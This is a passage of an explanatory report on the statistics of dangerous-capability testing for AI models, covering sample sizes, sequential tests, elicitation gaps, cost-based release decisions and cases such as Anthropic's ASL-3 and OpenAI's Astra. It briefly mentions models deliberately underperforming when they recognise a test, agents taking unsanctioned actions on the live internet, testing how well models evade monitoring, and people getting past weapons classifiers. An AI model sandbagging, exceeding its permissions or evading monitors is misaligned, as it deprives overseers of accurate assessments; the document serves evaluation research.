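Sudden jumps are harder to deal with. For example, OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose steeply between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and nobody could have predicted that rise from the first score alone. OpenAI's August warning about Astra, issued after a few days of internal evaluations, is weaker evidence of a jump because the model may have improved gradually before anyone ran those tests.

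Some jumps are predictable with a finer measurement. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and one failure ruins it:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

The attack goes from rarely working to usually working while each step improves by only a few points. Testing harmless versions of the steps lets an evaluator anticipate this jump, which would seem sudden if they tested only complete attacks. The method of Jones and colleagues has the same advantage because it tracks a probability instead of waiting for a failure.

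This only works if the evaluator knows the steps and the model cannot skip or repeat them. If the model can easily do 19 of 20 steps but cannot do the other one, the attack fails every time until a new tool or skill makes that step possible. Testing each step separately would at least identify the one the model cannot do.

Such tests must also be precise, because the difference between 95% and 97% per step decides which side of a 50% threshold the attack falls on. Measuring a 95% success rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 attempts. Few evaluators would run that many complete attacks, but it can be practical to repeat harmless steps thousands of times. But if poor prompting or missing tools lower the model's success rate in those attempts, the forecast will put the boundary further away than it is.

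## What it takes to show that a capability is absent

Harmless tasks can suggest that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but evaluators often rely on failed attempts at the dangerous task itself. No number of failures proves that the success rate is zero, but enough of them can show that it is probably below a chosen threshold. A model above the threshold could still fail every attempt by chance, and evaluators would then miss the danger.

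### How many failures in a row

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below 5% for a model exactly at the threshold, the evaluator needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Threshold | Failures in a row for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
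| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a behavior's rate is below a low threshold *p* takes about 3/*p* trials in which the behavior never occurs. Drug researchers use the same relationship in reverse, as the rule of three: if none of *n* patients has a side effect, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to these requests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 174. But a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same result 59% of the time.

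Requiring the model to fail every attempt also causes false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% is below a 1% threshold, but it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. The evaluator can allow one success by planning 473 attempts from the start, or two successes by planning 628.

### When an attacker can keep trying

An attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The threshold for the success rate on a single attempt therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. The table shows how many consecutive failures an evaluator must observe to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the attacker's overall chance of success is below a chosen level.

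| Attacker's attempts | Overall chance below 50% | Below 10% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 29,808 |
| 1,000 | 4,322 | 28,434 | 298,073 |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 10%, the evaluator has to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. That many attempts is feasible for short automated tasks but not for sixteen-hour runs.

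The table assumes the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once whether it worked, but someone with 100 recipes for a pathogen, only one of them correct, may need months of laboratory work to find the right one. Repeated attempts also help less if the model always fails against one target and always succeeds against another, because the attacker then has to change targets instead of trying again.

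### What counts as one attempt

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but benchmark questions often come in families built from the same template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 questions per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the evaluator needs about 1,017 questions to match 299 independent ones. Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation for rare events, but any positive correlation makes a clean result less convincing.

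An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adjusting each one to the previous reply, has made one attempt by this standard. A second attempt would mean starting again, ideally with a different expert.

Published results often leave out numbers that readers need. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figures don't show what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total.

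### Deciding while the tests are running

If an evaluator restarts the count after every success, a model whose true success rate is exactly 1% is certain to pass, because it will eventually fail 299 times in a row, after about 1,900 attempts on average. More generally, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that ordinary statistical tests lose their protection against error if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look right.

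The **sequential probability ratio test** (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the evaluator check after every attempt. It compares two possible success rates, one dangerous and one acceptably low. Take 1% and 0.1%. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it as follows:

1. After a success, multiply the ratio by 0.01/0.001 = 10.
2. After a failure, multiply it by 0.99/0.999, which lowers it by about 0.9%.
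3. If the ratio reaches 20, conclude that the model is dangerous.
4. If it falls to 1/20, conclude that the capability is absent at the 1% threshold.
5. Otherwise, run another attempt.

The ratio measures how much better the dangerous rate explains the results than the low rate does. Stopping when the ratio reaches 20 or 1/20 keeps the chance of each kind of error at or below 5% when the true rate is one of the two being compared. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 attempts. One success raises the number of failures needed to pass by about 254, and a model that succeeds twice within the first 179 attempts is judged dangerous.

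If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 420 attempts on average. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs 628 to keep both error rates below 5%, so the sequential test uses about a third fewer. But if the true rate lies between the two rates the test compares, a single search can run well past 628 attempts.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive such a test for AI evaluations. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims, because they lacked statistical power at the thresholds those claims implied. The models may still have lacked the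 capabilities.

The paper also provides corrections for testing many capabilities at once. Suppose an evaluator tests ten capabilities with 299 attempts each, and the model is exactly at the 1% threshold on all ten. The chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 attempts per capability. The Simes correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard to each successive one, but it requires some assumptions about how the results are related.

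An evaluator who will clear a model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need a correction, because a model with any dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability. The correction matters when the evaluator publishes ten separate verdicts and wants all of them to be right.

### Many tests, few crossings

In a search for a boundary, more tests usually mean more crossings. But when an evaluator is trying to show that a capability is absent and the true rate is below the threshold, none of the attempts is a crossing, so the evaluator can run 2,995 of them without using any of the crossing budget.

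If the capability is present, a sequential test limits the exposure. With a true success rate of 1%, the test above ends after roughly 250 attempts on average, two or three of which succeed. With a true rate of 58%, as in the sixteen-hour condition of the earlier cyber example, it usually ends after three or four attempts.

Failed attempts can still do harm in other ways. In AISI's tests, for example, some agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. If one run in 1,000 causes an incident, 2,995 runs have a 95% chance of causing at least one. Thorough testing therefore adds little risk only when containment makes failures harmless.

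### The highest danger detected

A series of tests may cover many levels of danger, from simple attacks to catastrophic ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when evaluators judge an AI system by the most dangerous thing they have seen it do.

They place danger on a single scale. Let *yₜ* be the system's true level at time *t*, and let *ŷ* be the highest level that any test detects. The function *r*(*u*) describes how sensitive the tests are at level *u*. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is then

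*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *yₜ*.

The formula follows from dividing the scale into tiny steps. In a step of width d*u*, the tests detect the system's ability with probability *r*(*u*)d*u*. The estimate stays at or below *y* only if the tests detect nothing in any step between *y* and the true level. Multiplying the probabilities of detecting nothing in each of those steps gives the exponential.

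Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and a system has reached 7. If the tests have a sensitivity of 2 everywhere, the chance of missing the danger is exp(−2 × 2), or about 2%. If their sensitivity is 0.5, the chance is exp(−0.5 × 2), or 37%.

The model predicts two kinds of failure, underestimation and late detection. With constant sensitivity *r*, the estimate is on average about 1/*r* below the true level once the system is well above zero. That is half a level for the better tests and two levels for the weaker ones. If danger rises by one level per time step, the better tests detect the crossing of the threshold after an average delay of 0.5 steps and the weaker tests after about 1.5. These averages exclude cases in which the tests never detect the crossing.

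Both failures get worse if evaluators run out of suitable tests for the most capable systems. Bova and colleagues let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6. The table shows the chance that the evaluators haven't noticed the crossing by the time the system reaches level 10.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Same sensitivity above level 6 | Sensitivity of 0.1 above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005% | 9% |
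| 0.5 | 8% | 41% |

Repeating the easier tests would not fix this, because they cannot detect the higher levels. But evaluators who only ran tests above the threshold would have little warning that a system was approaching it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

The model is more useful for comparing testing strategies than for calculating real risks. It assumes that tests never give false alarms and that one scale can rank every danger. The sensitivity of real evaluations also proved hard to work out from published reports.

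### Errors that more trials leave in place

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study finds no side effects, readers ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The sample sizes above address only the number of trials. A model can fail thousands of trials because its evaluators used poor prompts or left out a tool it needed.

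Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a clear case of a test missing a capability. In the original version of a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with repeated attempts.

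Suppose an evaluator had run 1,000 attempts with the original setup and seen 50 successes. They could correctly conclude, with more than 95% confidence, that the success rate with that setup was below 7%. More attempts would make the estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 71%.

A test result gives a lower bound on a model's ability. A success shows that the model can do the task under some conditions, and later failures with other tools or prompts do not change that. A failure does not rule out success with a better setup, so it cannot by itself show that a capability is absent. That claim has to hold for every setup that a user or attacker could reach.

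Running more trials cannot make up for a setup that fails to bring out a dangerous ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the evaluator's setup cannot bring out the ability even if the model has it, and that with a working setup the model succeeds on 1% of attempts. With a working setup, there is a 5% chance that 299 attempts all fail, so the total chance of missing the ability is 20% + 80% × 5% = 24%. After 2,995 attempts it falls to about 20%, and more attempts cannot lower it any further.

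Evaluators can check their methods with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If they cannot draw the ability out of that model, their failure with a new one means little. Kaur measures the evidence from a failed campaign, meaning one complete effort by skilled testers, as

(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁),

where *q*₁ is the chance that the campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. A benchmark meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide the same evidence. If *q*₀ were 85% instead, the campaign would count for only a factor of 1.5, because it would usually succeed against either model. These percentages are illustrative,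 and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the success rate of its methods on a positive control.

Outside evaluators often lack the access or time to use their best methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator could complete 299 sixteen-hour runs in a week with 30 machines in parallel, but would have little time left to study the failures and build better tools.

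Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can send queries and read the outputs. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, which can make measurements less noisy. At the highest level, they have full access to the model's internals and permission to train it further, which can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. Each step up can reduce the chance of missing a danger, but it also gives outsiders more opportunity to leak or misuse the model.

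A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, in which case repeating the test will mostly repeat the misleading result.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Negative results can still be useful for judging misuse, because evaluators only have to be better at drawing out a capability than the attackers they are worried about. A developer can help by giving evaluators versions of the model without safety training, as long as attackers cannot steal those versions. This argument is more convincing when the attackers are amateur criminals than when they work for a well-funded government. It also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

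UK AISI considers the argument from inability good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach a danger threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a model succeeds 1% of the time, only a very large elicitation gap could make the conclusion wrong, while at 40% a much smaller gap would be enough. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% shows that very large gaps do occur.

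### What finite tests can certify

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask which conclusions a limited number of tests can support in principle. Evaluators who draw tasks at random from a known source can estimate the model's average success rate on that source without assuming anything about how the model works. All the sample sizes above are for estimates of this kind.

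A claim about every task in a large family is much harder to support. Suppose there are a million possible tasks and a model can complete only 100 of them, all dangerous. If an evaluator tests 2,995 tasks chosen at random, there is a 74% chance that the sample includes none of those 100. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, unless something links the tested tasks to the untested ones, a model that is harmless on every task can produce the same test results as one that is dangerous on some untested tasks.

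A few random tests can be enough if the system being tested has the right structure. In one class of simple functions that Wu and colleagues discuss, any function with an error is wrong on exactly half of its inputs, so ten random tests would miss the error less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody has shown that language models have this property. The assumptions in earlier sections, such as smoothness or steadily rising danger, also let evaluators draw conclusions about untested conditions from tested ones, but with less certainty.

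Even a claim about average performance holds only for tasks drawn from the same source as those in the test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, so they may instead test whether a model can help with multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. Statistical confidence about those questions does not automatically extend to laboratory work. Deliberately choosing difficult cases can make a test more relevant, but Zhou and colleagues show that passing such an audit certifies a system as robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a serious weakness whenever one exists.

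Evaluators can also miss a danger because they never thought to test for it. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. They build on an older method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which puts this chance at about 5 in 1,000 if five kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions. The newer method gives an upper limit on the chance that remains valid no matter when the developer stops testing. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than limits based on the older method.

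The basic version requires test sessions that resemble future use, though an extension allows for known differences between them. It also needs a way to recognise each failure, so it cannot count a dangerous ability that the tests never bring out. Because the limit applies to how often new kinds of failure appear, a developer could meet it without discovering the rarest and most harmful kind.

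## What a missed danger costs and how to decide under doubt

Even a long series of tests leaves some conditions in doubt, and somebody has to decide whether to treat them as safe. That decision depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose a condition has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *m* be the cost of a missed danger and *a* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the condition as safe has an expected cost of *pm*, and treating it as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*. Treating it as dangerous is therefore cheaper when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which is the same as

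*p* > *a*/(*a* + *m*).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 1% chance of danger. The table applies the rule to the four candidates from earlier sections, whose chances of danger are 0.003% for A, 6.7% for D, 31% for B and 69% for C.

| Cost of a missed danger | Cut-off | Treated as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | A, D and B |
| 3 times a false alarm | 25% | A and D |
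| 19 times | 5% | A |
| 99 times | 1% | A |
| 99,999 times | 0.001% | None |

The consequences of errors can also differ between conditions. Most customers may use short runs without tools, so a false alarm there would affect many customers. Long runs with security tools have fewer users and could do more damage, so they call for a lower cut-off.

### A confidence level is a cost ratio

Evaluators usually choose a confidence level, such as 95%, without mentioning how bad each kind of error would be. But Zanette and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that the choice implies a ratio between the losses from the two kinds of error. They include a point in the estimated region if its probability of belonging there is above δ. This rule minimizes expected loss when wrongly including a point has a loss of δ and wrongly leaving one out has a loss of 1 − δ.

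If the estimated region is the safe one, a point wrongly included in it is a missed danger. A 95% level therefore treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 99% level treats it as 99 times as bad. Someone who picks 95% out of habit applies the same ratio of 19 to a defaced website and to a pandemic.

The ratio reverses if the estimated region is the dangerous one. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a model *is* dangerous before acting treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger, and so would release a model with a 90% chance of being dangerous.

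The lemma applies to each condition separately. A conservative estimate limits the chance of any mistake in the whole region, so it implies a higher ratio for each point. In the earlier example with ten tests on a line, a 95% guarantee for the region required each point to be safe with 98.7% probability, a ratio of about 76.

### When one more test is worth running

An evaluator in doubt can also run another test before deciding. The test is useful only if its result could change the decision, and if it turns out to be a crossing, it adds a third cost, the harm from exposure. Let *p* be the probability that the test is a crossing, *e* the expected harm from a crossing, and *r* the cost of running the test. The test is worth running if it lowers the expected cost of the final decision by more than *r* + *pe*.

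In an invented example, a false alarm costs $1 million and a missed danger costs $99 million. A test consists of 20 attempts and costs $10,000 to run. A test that is a crossing also causes $1 million of harm on average. The cut-off is 1%, so without another test the evaluator would treat both D and C as dangerous.

| | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | 6.7% | 69% |
| Expected cost of deciding now | $933,000 | $309,000 |
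| Chance that the test clears the condition | 42% | 4% |
| Expected cost of deciding after the test | $630,000 | $278,000 |
| Saving from the test | $303,000 | $31,000 |
| Running cost and expected exposure | $77,000 | $701,000 |

Between C and D, only D is worth testing. If crossings did no harm, C would also be worth testing, because the saving of $31,000 exceeds the cost of running the test. D is not worth testing if a crossing costs more than about $4.4 million.

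Testing A would save almost nothing, because one more result is very unlikely to change the verdict. Yet the strict rule for safe exploration allowed only A and forbade D. That rule limits crossings but does not account for what the evaluator would gain from one.

This calculation covers only the next test and one condition at a time. It can therefore undervalue a test that would be decisive when combined with another, or one that also helps classify neighbouring conditions.

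### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows *m* for the worst cases. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that confident figures for the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons, or for the expected damage, are not currently feasible. Anthropic instead set itself the qualitative task of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It rejected a stricter reading of its policy partly because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits, which is still a comparison of *a* with *m*, made without numbers.

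The rule can help even then, because it depends only on how many times as bad a missed danger is as a false alarm, and a rough estimate is often enough. Clearing D makes sense only if that ratio is below 14. People who put it at 50 and people who put it at 5,000 should both decline to clear D, even though they disagree enormously about the harm.

Very large harms cause a different problem, because almost every model then counts as dangerous under the rule, whatever its test results. If *m* is a million times *a*, the cut-off is about one in a million. An evaluator with even a 1% doubt about whether the test setup could bring out the ability will rarely get the probability of danger that low, however many attempts fail. Minimising average loss is also harder to defend for a catastrophe than for small losses, which even out over many decisions. One alternative is to first set a maximum acceptable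 probability of catastrophe, then compare expected losses only among the options that stay below it.

A developer also bears the losses from a delayed release, while most victims of an attack would be strangers. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set *m* too low and clear models too readily.

False alarms can also do serious harm, some of it by reducing safety. Restricting a model that finds software flaws also keeps it from people who would repair them. And with a cut-off of 1%, up to 99 in 100 warnings may be false, so people may learn to ignore them. Suppose each false alarm makes staff one percentage point more likely to ignore a later warning about a real danger. If a missed danger costs 99 times as much as a false alarm (*m* = 99*a*), this adds 0.99*a* to the cost of a false alarm and raises the cut-off from 1% to about 2%.

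A developer can avoid some of these costs by releasing a model with safeguards instead of withholding it. Suppose the safeguards always cost a tenth as much as a false alarm and prevent 90% of the harm from a missed danger. With *m* again at 99 times *a*, these are the expected costs in units of *a*:

| Chance of danger | Release freely | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **0.05** | 0.10 | 1.00 |
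| 1% | 0.99 | **0.20** | 0.99 |
| 6.7% (D) | 6.6 | **0.76** | 0.93 |
| 31% (B) | 31 | 3.2 | **0.69** |

Safeguards have the lowest expected loss when the chance of danger is between about 0.1% and 8%. Within that range, a developer can act without first settling whether the model is dangerous. But the upper end depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only half the harm, withholding the model would become the better choice at about 2%.

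### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, for any model that reached the policy's lower weapons threshold. Anthropic also had to apply them if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for Level 3 protections, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic started preparing the protections for its next frontier model before it knew whether that model would need them, because it wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice in running them.

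The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, tested at about the same time, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that these results did not establish that Opus 4 was dangerous, but released it under ASL-3 as a precaution and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up.

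A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The protections are the same in both cases, but a precautionary release does not help locate the boundary.

The precaution was a small burden compared with withholding the model. It consisted mainly of classifiers, separate models that block a narrow range of answers about weapons. Anthropic expected them to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate requests. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Developers can measure how hard such classifiers are to get past even when they cannot estimate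 *m*. However, Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

For a time, Anthropic continued to prefer safeguards to delay. In February 2026 it withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals kept racing (The Next Web, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). In August it said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). But in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

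### OpenAI plans for High, then meets Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI went further and took precautions for models it had not yet tested, based on the steep rise in capture-the-flag scores described earlier. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can develop working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

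Practice exercises do not show that a model can do either of these things, so the scores did not establish that any model had reached High. But performance was rising fast enough for the next release to reach it. OpenAI trained its models to refuse harmful requests, expanded its monitoring and prepared a programme to give vetted defenders greater access. About two months later, in February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. A developer that had waited for a positive test would have had to delay the finished model while it built those protections, or release the model without them.

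Within six months, on August 7, OpenAI concluded after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI later acknowledged that the wider tightening of its research systems, much of it a response to the Hugging Face incident, had caused great cost and delay.

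By September 1, OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

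Those extra tests were crossings, and they produced working attacks on real software, so OpenAI had to notify the software's makers. The tests were probably still worth running, because the result affected who could use the model and with which protections. Axios reported that OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28 and planned to release Astra with its strongest cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

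The August precaution turned out to be justified, because without it OpenAI would have run a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But a single outcome is a poor test of a cautious rule. With a cut-off of 1%, treating Astra as dangerous could have been the right decision even if it had proved safe.

Competition makes such decisions harder to repeat. If rivals carry on, a company that pauses loses customers as well as time, which raises *a* and therefore the company's cut-off. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure. If all companies stopped at the same points, each would lose less from a false alarm.

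### Limits measured by perplexity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such common limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, 2026. The limits would restrict how capable AI becomes relative to people and could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, so a developer in doubt would have to wait, as if the next step were dangerous.

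Their suggested yardstick is **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has one of 1. Developers usually report its logarithm, the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published loss figures for the company's models, measured on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

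Perplexity is an attractive proxy because measuring it involves no dangerous task and so no crossings. It also changes gradually. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not register what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which set loss beside Anthropic's internal index of capability:

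| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose companies had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.88, and that danger began at an index of 145. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which would have been safe, and allowed o3, which would have been dangerous. Moving the limit would not fix this, because any limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5. Loss also tracked the index poorly among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

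Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss alone would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not their values.

It is unclear how much progress would continue under a fixed limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over reliably, particularly if the limit left developers with no other way to improve their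 models.

These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But evading monitoring is itself a dangerous capability, so testing for it would bring back the crossings that measuring perplexity avoids.

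Altman and Brockman left the hardest parts of their proposal open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers must prove that their safeguards work before each step, but nobody has yet specified how strong the proof must be. Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could at least check the measurements.

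## Whether the methods carry over to language models

Researchers developed most of these search methods for explosives, drugs, robots and computer simulations. For the full approach to work on a language model, five things have to be true:

1. Similar test conditions give similar performance.
2. The evaluator knows some conditions that are safe to start from.
3. A test result reflects what the model can really do.
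4. The capability function stays the same during the search.
5. Crossings cost enough to justify extra tests.

A search that relies only on danger rising steadily doesn't need the first condition, and one that allows a fixed number of failures doesn't need the second.

### Similar conditions, similar results

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) fits a Gaussian process to a language model's scores across skills. In its system, ACE, one language model divides mathematics into 78 narrow skills and writes 8,529 problems, about 109 per skill. Software places each skill's description on a map, with similar descriptions close together. The capability function gives the tested model's score at each point, and ACE assumes this function is smooth. After testing each skill, ACE updates the Gaussian process and chooses the next skill.

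An experiment with ACE on OpenAI's o3-mini compared two rules for choosing which skill to test next, using half the skills for the search and the other half to check the predictions. One rule tests the skill whose score is most uncertain, and the other tests the skill that should most reduce uncertainty across all skills. Prediction errors fell at a similar rate under both, but the second rule reduced uncertainty faster. The experiment did not include random choice, so it doesn't show how many tests ACE saves. It also shows little about the conditions that matter for danger, because ACE's map measures how similar two topics are, while an evaluator of cyberattacks needs to know how similar a four-hour condition is to an eight-hour one.

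There is also good evidence against smoothness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A Gaussian process that treated the original and reworded requests as neighbours would predict nearly the same probability for both.

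An evaluator can get around this by averaging over many wordings and tasks and searching only over conditions where performance plausibly changes smoothly, such as time or network size. A new tool can make performance jump, so each set of tools may need its own search.

Averaging hides the worst cases. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini each of 100 harmful requests repeatedly. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% chance that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, and an attacker needs only one such request. Averages are therefore more useful for measuring whether a model can complete an attack than whether it will refuse to help with one.

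### A safe place to start

The obvious safe starting point is a short run without tools, but the evidence that it is safe usually comes from an earlier model. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores jumped between models, as described earlier, so an evaluator with a threshold of 50% who assumed the newer model was still safe would have crossed the threshold on the first test.

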